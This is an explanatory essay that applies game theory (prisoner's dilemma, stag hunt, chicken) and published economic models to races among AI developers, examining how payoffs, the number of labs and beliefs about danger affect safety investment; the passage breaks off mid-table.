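# Competitive technology races: changing the incentives without stopping the competition

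## What it means to change a race without ending it

A technology race is a contest to develop a technology, with larger rewards for those who develop it before their rivals. Companies race for patents, and scientists race to publish a result first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect a race wherever each competitor prefers first place to second, second to third, and so on. The prize is the extra reward for being first or ahead. A race can also go on without a finish line, as when companies compete year after year to stay ahead and the current leader earns more than the rest.

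Many races are beneficial because competition tends to bring better products sooner. But when speed causes harm that everyone shares, rivals may go faster and take more risks than any of them would choose if they could decide together. One remedy is to forbid the behaviour. Another is to leave it possible but change how much rivals gain from it, through a norm, a rule or a new technology. Fisheries, employers, scientific journals, stock exchanges and states in arms races have all tried some version of this, with mixed results, and the developers of advanced AI now face a similar problem.

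In AI the competitors are companies, with countries behind them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier (the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time) as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models, as do dozens of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Karpf (2026), a critic of the companies, describes a race for market share and investors' money in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, adds talent, test scores, artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* points out that countries want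 the strongest systems for their security. Only two parts of this competition are at issue here, the speed of research that makes AI more capable and the cutting of safety work to gain speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next AI. The evidence that companies cut safety work to gain speed is weaker. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that two researchers accuse AI companies of having run models internally without safeguards many times, but the accusation leaves open whether haste was the reason.

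### Three things that stopping a race can mean

When rushing an activity makes it dangerous, someone could reduce the danger by banning rushing, by removing the advantage of rushing, or by preventing the harm while people rush as before. None of these ends the race, though it is easy to say that they do.

A ban forbids a particular activity but lets the competition continue. Siegler gives the example of a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but the race is still on. Amodei's November outline for American legislation includes a rule of this kind, which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe as a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. A ban needs someone to enforce it and a defined scope, and competitors may respond with displacement, moving the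 race to an activity the ban does not cover.

When payoffs change so that rushing earns less than taking time, competitors stop rushing by choice. The activity continues, and nobody has to forbid anything. A fishing quota that guarantees each boat a share of the catch is meant to work this way. Crews still fish, but they gain much less from reaching the fish first.

Another way to change a race is to leave the behaviour the same but remove one of its consequences, as contraception lets people have sex without a pregnancy. The counterpart in AI would be a safety technique that takes so little time and money that a hurried developer could be as safe as a patient one. Developers could then race as hard as they liked. The worry is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because protection has made each one less dangerous.

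These outcomes need different tests of success. The test of a ban is whether people violate it or move the activity elsewhere. If the payoff has changed, the rush should fade even where nobody polices it. But if a technology prevents the harmful consequence, the speed of the race doesn't show whether the technology worked, and only the amount of harm matters. It would be a mistake to judge contraception by whether people have less sex, and policymakers could make the same mistake with AI.

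### A race in four numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, describes the middle case precisely. A payoff is a single number for what a competitor gets from a choice, given what the others choose. It combines everything the competitor cares about, such as revenue, reputation and its share of the harm from a disaster. In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or fast. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

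| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Being fast earns A one more point either way, so A can choose it without predicting what B will do. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had been careful.

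An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice. Here it is an equilibrium for both developers to be fast, because if only one switches to being careful, its payoff falls from 2 to 1. It is not an equilibrium for both to be careful, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to speed while the other stays careful. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

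Many people in AI describe their own position in similar terms. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, describes competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. They would be right under the payoffs in the table, so reconciling the two depends on whether somebody can change those payoffs.

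Suppose the payoff for speed against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because customers avoid a developer that skipped its tests or because a short lead is no longer worth much. A developer facing a careful rival now gets 3 from care and only 2.5 from speed, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium without anyone forbidding speed. Mutual speed is still an equilibrium, because a developer facing a fast rival gets 2 from speed and 1 from care.

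This second game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers his share of the stag to a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a hare gets nothing. In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, but here the equivalent choice, speed, yields 2.5 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one. The philosopher Brian Skyrms allows for this variation in *The Stag Hunt*, as long as the difference is small.

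The outcome of a stag hunt depends on trust. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Then care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and speed is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Care is the better choice once *p* exceeds two thirds. In the original game, care is worth one point less than speed at every value of *p*, so trust could not make care the better choice. The cut also has to be large enough. Reducing the 4 to 3.5 would have achieved nothing, since 3.5 still beats 3, and an observer might have concluded from the failure that prizes don't influence behaviour.

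Now suppose the payoff for speed against a careful rival stays at 2.5, and the payoff for care against a fast rival rises from 1 to 2.5, say through an agreement that gives a developer that held back a share of the winnings. Care then earns 3 against a careful rival, compared with 2.5 for speed, and 2.5 against a fast rival, compared with 2 for speed. Care is the best choice whatever the rival does, so A no longer has to trust B.

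It would be a mistake to raise the payoff of 1 for being careful against a fast rival without also lowering the payoff of 4 for being fast against a careful one. That would produce the game of chicken, named after two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the stable outcome is one careful developer and one fast one. A prefers care only if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is below one third, so good news about B's intentions can make A speed up.

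| Change to the original payoffs | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a fast rival | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast (4 against 3) | Fast (2 against 1) | Both fast |
| 4 cut to 2.5 | Careful (3 against 2.5) | Fast (2 against 1) | Both careful, or both fast |
| 4 cut to 2.5, 1 raised to 2.5 | Careful (3 against 2.5) | Careful (2.5 against 2) | Both careful |
| Only the 1 raised, to 2.5 | Fast (4 against 3) | Careful (2.5 against 2) | One careful, one fast |
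| Fine of 1.5 for being fast | Careful (3 against 2.5) | Careful (1 against 0.5) | Both careful |

The fine in the last row lowers the payoff of 4 to 2.5, as before, but it also takes 1.5 from a fast developer whose rival is fast too, which removes the bad equilibrium. The fine also blurs the line between a ban and a change of payoff. Askell and colleagues note that regulation either removes the option of underinvesting in safety or makes that option more expensive. If a ban were backed by a fine of only half a point, each developer would still gain by being fast, and both would break the law.

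The distinction between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt affects how we should interpret what the companies say. In the September 2026 interview *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says that Anthropic and OpenAI see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance doesn't help in a strict prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that felt sure of its rival's restraint would go fast and collect the payoff of 4. Only a deal with penalties could hold it back. If assurance would be enough for these companies, they are in a stag hunt, which is much easier to solve. We can't tell from their public statements which game they are in, because a company in either one has reason to call for everyone to slow down together.

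### Five ways to make care pay

Askell and colleagues use letters instead of numbers for the same four payoffs: *a* when both developers are careful, *b* for a careful developer whose rival is fast, *c* for a fast developer whose rival is careful, and *d* when both are fast. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and they warn against confusing this with an end to competition. Two companies can both refuse to skimp on safety tests and still compete to build the better model.

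A developer gains from care when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Each of the five quantities in this inequality corresponds to one of the five factors that, according to Askell and colleagues, make cooperation more likely.

| Factor | Quantity | In the example | Ways to bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* | Confidence that the rival will be careful | Disclosure, and verification by outsiders |
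| Shared upside | *a* | Raise the 3 | Joint research, or a shared prize |
| Low exposure | *b* | Raise the 1 | A secure share for each competitor, as with fishing quotas, or a shared prize |
| Low advantage | *c* | Cut the 4 | Rules that make a small lead worth less, in job offers, scientific credit or stock trading; arms control that removes the gain from moving first |
| Shared downside | *d* | Lower the 2 | Penalties for speed, or better evidence of the danger |

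The means in the last column usually affect more than one row. A common rule that binds every competitor at once can lower both *c* and *d* through its penalties, and it also raises *p* if competitors expect one another to obey. A norm can do something similar without a regulator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. If so, companies gain staff by being careful (a higher *b*) and lose them by being careless (a lower *c*), while the competition for staff remains as fierce as before. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own account, and he runs Anthropic. He also concedes that this influence is strongest for the leading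 company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Shared downside is the factor to be most careful with, because its effect depends on the game. In a stag hunt, fear of what happens if everyone rushes is a reason for restraint. In the original game, though, lowering the payoff when both rush from 2 to 0.5 and changing nothing else produces chicken again, where a developer that expects its rival to back down from a catastrophe has a strong reason to press on.

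Protective technology instead raises the payoff when both developers go fast. Suppose that accidents account for the whole difference between the 3 and the 2, and that a new safety method prevents them all. Both developers still go fast, but they now get 3 each, so the race no longer leaves them worse off. If the method prevents only half the loss, the 2 becomes 2.5. In the stag hunt above, the confidence a developer needs that the other will choose care before it does the same then rises from two thirds to three quarters. A partial safeguard can therefore make a race safer while making restraint harder to agree on.

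Developers act on the payoffs they expect, so correcting false beliefs about the prize or the danger can change the game even if nothing else changes.

A table with two players and two choices leaves out a lot, and it may be unclear which table applies. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, match races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken. But when they had a language model sort 604 AI risks that involve several actors, the average risk fitted about three games. They had told the model to be inclusive, which raises that number, but the result is still a reason to doubt any claim that the AI race is simply a prisoner's dilemma.

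Askell and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real developers interact repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and retaliate against haste, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-time game. Other factors the game leaves out make cooperation harder. Care comes in degrees, and rivals may disagree about whether a company has kept its word. A company may also unintentionally cut safety work too far because nobody there foresaw the effects, and better payoffs are unlikely to help much with that.

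## Why competing AI developers go faster than they would together

Economists began to build formal models of technology races around 1980, usually with patents as the example. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model and several that followed, a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of making the discovery. Nobody can pull ahead, so every firm competes hard until one succeeds. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) instead lets experience build up, and assumes that the patent is worth too little to pay for two research programmes. If the follower cannot overtake, it gives up at once, however small the leader's head start, because both firms can foresee that it would have to drop out later. If it can overtake, for example by reaching an intermediate discovery first, the firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and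 the follower drops out once the gap is wide enough. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985, 1987) also studied how followers come to give up. In all of these models, a firm that hurries risks only its own money. Models of AI races keep the prize for coming first, but add a disaster that haste makes more likely and that harms every competitor.

### Safety as the price of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that is still a reference point for later work on AI races. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s*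 is the winning team's level of safety.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be purely commercial, without any hatred. For example, a company that would get half as much from a rival's safe success as from its own has an enmity of 0.5.

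Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

- Let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, the chance of a safe outcome times the value of a rival's success.
- Overtake, which is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ, because the follower's own AI will be safe only with that probability.

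The follower lets the leader win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is more than 1. The results for a lead of 0.2 are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety (0.2 divided by enmity) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

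The leader doesn't take more care because doing so would let a less careful team win. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by letting the leader win. It would get almost 0.3 by overtaking with a safety level just under 0.3, so it would overtake.

In this model, the winner is safer when its lead is larger, and two exactly level teams take no precautions unless their enmity is zero. The danger is also lower when capabilities differ widely between teams, because cutting precautions then seldom changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, though they think the technology largely determines how much advantage it brings.

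The model depends on the assumption that precautions slow developers down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the time and computing power that safety work takes. It cites major labs that had recently shut down their safety teams as evidence that developers try to keep this tax as small as possible. This evidence is weak, because a company can close a team for many reasons.

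### The prize and the harm to others

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety effort once, and the model doesn't include time, so no team can slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead holds safety effort constant and lets AI companies choose their speed.

In Gan's model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It grows with capability and with the speed of progress, and it shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. Under Gan's assumptions, a year of safety research at the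 usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two thirds. A slower lab reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard there.

Competing labs go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. One is the contest for the prize, commercial leadership. With Gan's figures, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are level. The other labs lose whatever chance one lab gains, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from going faster. The other reason is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a lab's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses, but each lab counts only the loss of its own.

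Gan measures these motives with a hurdle, the smallest cut in danger for which a lab would accept one more month of delay. The calculation goes like this:

1. A month of delay costs a lab 0.25 percent of its payoff because later money is worth less than earlier money, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls. The total is 2.75 percent.
2. Each lab is the source of a third of the danger. If it alone slows down, the danger falls by only a third as much as it would if all three did.
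3. So the lab accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the danger by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percent.

The lab's delay would also make its two rivals safer, but the lab gains nothing from their added safety. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. Each lab loses only the 0.25 percent from a month's delay, and the danger falls by the full amount. This lowers the hurdle to 0.25 percent, a thirty-third of what it was.

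For *N* competing labs, each lab's hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, while under a common rule it is *r*. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake, and κ measures how strongly a month's head start affects the odds of winning. Gan uses 0.25 percent for *r*, 0.5 for π and 0.075 for κ. With three labs, this gives a hurdle of 8.25 percent, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. These figures are percentage points of the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period, so a month's delay that just meets the 8.25 percent hurdle would lower a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

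Removing one motive at a time gives four cases. Each cell shows the hurdle, the share of computing power that labs put into research, and the probability of catastrophe.

| | Each lab counts only its own loss | Each lab counts all the harm from its research |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed helps to win the prize** | 8.25%; research 50%; catastrophe 75% | 2.75%; research 3.1%; catastrophe 33% |
| **Speed does not help to win it** | 0.75%; research 0.33%; catastrophe 12% | 0.25%; research 0.06%; catastrophe 6% |

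The top left cell is the race, in which takeoff lasts 18 months. The bottom right cell gives the same result as a common rule, under which takeoff lasts 69 months. The labs still finish with a research share of only 0.06 percent because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it by almost 3,000 over 69 months.

How much of the 69-point gap between 75 and 6 percent each motive explains depends on which one we remove first. Without the contest, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest appears to explain 91 percent of the gap. But if we remove the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and the contest explains only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm needs three times as large a cut in danger as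 a lab that counts all of it before it will give up any private advantage, including its advantage in the contest.

Gan repeats the calculation assuming that racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and that a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent.

| Share of the gap that the contest explains | Racing at 75% danger | Racing at 25% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
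| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

The rest of the extra speed comes from the hazard externality, the harm to others that each developer neglects. On average, the contest accounts for more of it than this externality does in the more dangerous world, and for less in the less dangerous world.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research and that the prize makes up half of what is at stake. He then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at exactly the assumed speed, so of the two durations, only the 69 months is a result. The contest's role is also large partly because the method attributes to it whatever speed discounting and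 the hazard externality can't explain. If real labs hurry for another reason, such as doubting that the danger is anywhere near 75 percent, the method would attribute that to the contest too.

The model can't reproduce the assumed race if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Below that threshold, discounting and the hazard externality alone push the labs beyond a research share of 50 percent, so they would race even if leadership brought no prize. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, although he argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates.

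The model also fails to fit when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so hurrying through it reduces exposure more, and no strength of contest makes labs settle at 50 percent. With the contest at its original strength, labs facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put as much computing power into research as they can. This matters because the median forecasts Gan cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months.

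The long delay under a common rule is also somewhat doubtful. The labs in the model earn nothing until the end of the takeoff, and the model leaves out what customers would gain from better AI, so the labs lose little by waiting. When Gan allows the common rule to delay arrival by no more than 12 months, takeoff lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. That is still much lower than 75 percent, and companies seem more likely to accept a rule of this kind.

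### When two firms can hold each other back

The labs in Gan's model pick one speed and keep it. Real companies can speed up or slow down in response to a rival, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a risk that stays the same or grows with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

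Racing here means going at speed 1 forever. Pacing means going at speed *g* to stay level with the safety threshold, and involves no danger. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, it is easy to calculate when each can last.

Two firms that race together advance faster by 1 − *g* than two that pace together. Each firm gains from its own progress (α) and loses from its rival's (β), so racing makes its profit grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but also exposes it to the hazard λ. If λ is smaller than that increase in profit growth, either firm does better by racing, and pacing can't last.

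Next, suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. Slowing to the safe speed reduces the leader's profit growth by more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival doesn't slow down too. If λ is larger than that, the leader still gains by slowing for a while, so racing at all times can't be an equilibrium.

Between these two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, which gives these ranges:

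| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

The units are abstract, so nobody can get the answer by looking up today's hazard. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

In the example that figure is 0.9, inside the middle range. Per unit of current profit, two level firms at the threshold would each get 0.40 from pacing together, 16 percent more than the 0.345 they would get from racing together. But a small loss from slowing down alone is enough to keep the race going. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its still-racing rival catches up, it gets 0.3396, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing straight away.

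This is the stag hunt from the previous section, played over time. Pacing lasts because the firms can see and respond to each other's moves. If one firm speeds up, its rival soon does too, so the first firm gains little and brings back the danger. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the weaker this deterrent becomes.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do. Companies in the middle range would answer this way, though a public answer doesn't commit them to pausing.

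In the lowest range, racing is the only equilibrium, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma. But here both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both would prefer joint restraint. The firms therefore have nothing to agree on. The losses fall on outsiders, because the firms' payoffs include only their own profits, not whatever else a disaster destroys. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took those losses into account. A government might therefore have reason to step in even if the companies trusted each other completely.

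Whether firms do better to pause also depends on how far capabilities already exceed the safety threshold. Firms that are only slightly above it can wait for safety to catch up. If they are far above it, the wait would be long, and meanwhile their existing systems would remain dangerous and their profits would not grow. They then do better to keep racing, even at a level of hazard at which they would have paced themselves had they started at the threshold. An agreement that would have worked early can therefore fail later.

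*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, models firms that can never restart once they stop. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so stopping removes it. If firms see each other's decisions perfectly, they all stop by the point where one more step would raise a firm's profit by a smaller percentage than the hazard it adds, even if its rival stood still. But the leading firm never stops earlier than a monopolist would, so in this model rivalry can't make the industry more cautious than a single firm.

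### How the number of competitors changes the race

Many people expect a race to be more dangerous with more competitors, and the models mostly support this. In one case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The risk rises because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone would be, and a small lead leaves little room for safety. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance rises from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five.

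Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which extra teams make the outcome safer. It occurs when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

Gan finds that speed rises steeply with the number of labs. He assumes that the total danger at any given speed doesn't depend on how many labs there are, and he holds the prize and the value of each lab's business constant.

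| Number of labs | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the most possible) | 14.6 months | 81% |

Each added lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and makes each lab responsible for a smaller share of the danger. If each new lab instead brings its own danger, labs don't necessarily race harder once there are more than three. The total danger still rises in every case Gan computed, from one lab to five, because there are more sources of it.

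*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the race. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI. The industry's total resources are fixed, whereas adding a lab in Gan's model adds computing power. The paper finds that when more firms share the same resources, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety, which makes the race faster and more dangerous.

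They also find a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence. Above it, the expected value of building it is negative, but firms race anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 10 to the firm that builds the system and nothing to the others, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever builds it. The builder expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, which is −2, and would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while a rival goes ahead expects −0.4 × 20, which is −8, because staying out doesn't protect it from the catastrophe. If a rival will build the system anyway, the firm may as well try to win.

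Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. The article presents it as a reason some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This fits the companies' behaviour, but so would simpler explanations, such as a wish for good publicity, and the model provides no way to distinguish between them.

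The effect of government restrictions on chips or other resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make the outcome safer, because firms spend part of the resources on safety, but above that number it raises the risk of doom. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests that governments might combine a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

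The number of competitors may also stay small without intervention. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model the race as a contest in which every team spends resources whether or not it wins, so only the strongest teams find it worthwhile to enter. A race among three teams can still be dangerous, though, if Gan's figures are even roughly right.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. In Gan's model, a merger that reduces three labs to two would cut the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, about a third of what a common rule would achieve. But his calculation leaves out customers, who may face higher prices and worse products when two large competitors merge.

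### Which payoff matters most

Armstrong and colleagues emphasize the loser's payoff. If losing to a careful rival is nearly as good as winning, even a small lead is enough to allow complete safety. Shared technology, joint projects and common aims would all help, and correspond to what Askell and colleagues call low exposure. In Gan's more dangerous world, the winner's advantage is the main reason labs keep racing, so making a head start worth less would help most. In his less dangerous world, making each lab bear the harm it imposes on others would help more.

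Fudenberg and Koh treat the comparison between the hazard and the profit from greater capability as decisive. The damage that a rival's progress does to a firm, β, creates the range in which firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would coincide, and firms would race only when racing together was better for both. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on the payoff from staying out of the race. That payoff is low because staying out doesn't protect a firm from its rivals' mistakes, and the number of rivals determines how reckless they are.

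The models disagree most sharply about whether danger stops a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot race forever if the danger is high enough, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they may keep racing towards something they expect to hurt them. The difference comes from how much one firm can do to reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer at once. If any of several firms could cause a catastrophe, a firm that slows down is still exposed to the others. Gan's model falls in between, because each lab controls a third of the danger.

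The better assumption for AI depends on how far ahead the leader is. A company with a clear lead controls most of the danger from the most capable systems and can act on its fear. Gul describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as all close to the frontier, so no company has such a lead, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth.

The models also have different implications for whether to help a careful developer get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead is good because it lets the leader take more precautions without losing. But the teams in that model can't change their capabilities, so none of them compete for a lead. The labs in Gan's model do, and much of their haste comes from hoping to get one. A policy that rewards whoever is ahead could therefore let the winner take more precautions but still make every developer hurry more while competing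 for the lead.

Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model both assume that all competitors know how great the danger is and agree on it, but real developers don't. In either model, a developer that thinks the danger is low enough will race whatever its rivals do, and changing the prize may slow it less than persuading it that the danger is greater.

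## How beliefs about the prize and the danger decide whether to race

Nobody knows how much the winner of an AI race would gain, or how likely the race is to end in disaster. The public argument about what kind of game AI developers are playing is largely about these two unknowns.

### Three views of the AI race

The case for racing rests on the belief that the prize is decisive. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a supporter of this view, who argues that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction because a side that has already lost can't suddenly build its own system in retaliation. "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," Ash concludes, adding that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

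*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Many supporters of racing accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is dangerous. But they expect AI to improve itself so quickly that whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive advantage, and they think safe AGI would do so much good that it should come soon. In the payoff table for this view, each side gets 3 if neither races, but a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone can't produce restraint. Some officials reason similarly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals don't fully match people's.

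The main reply is that an unsafe race can end in a disaster that harms the winner too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* models this argument simply. Let 0 be the payoff if nobody builds the system, 1 the value of winning, *D* the loss each side suffers in a disaster, and *p* the chance that the winner's AI causes one. A side that builds while its rival holds back expects a payoff of (1 − *p*) − *pD*. If this is above 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below 0, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, so the game is a stag hunt.

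The race becomes a stag hunt when *p* passes 1/(1 + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent for someone who thinks a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if they think it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if they think it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in a stag hunt.

The formula doesn't include the cost of losing to a rival, so Ash's fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does affect how much trust a side needs. In the table, a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good. The last two columns show how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too.

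| Chance of disaster | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed if losing costs 1 | Confidence needed if losing costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | None is enough | None is enough |
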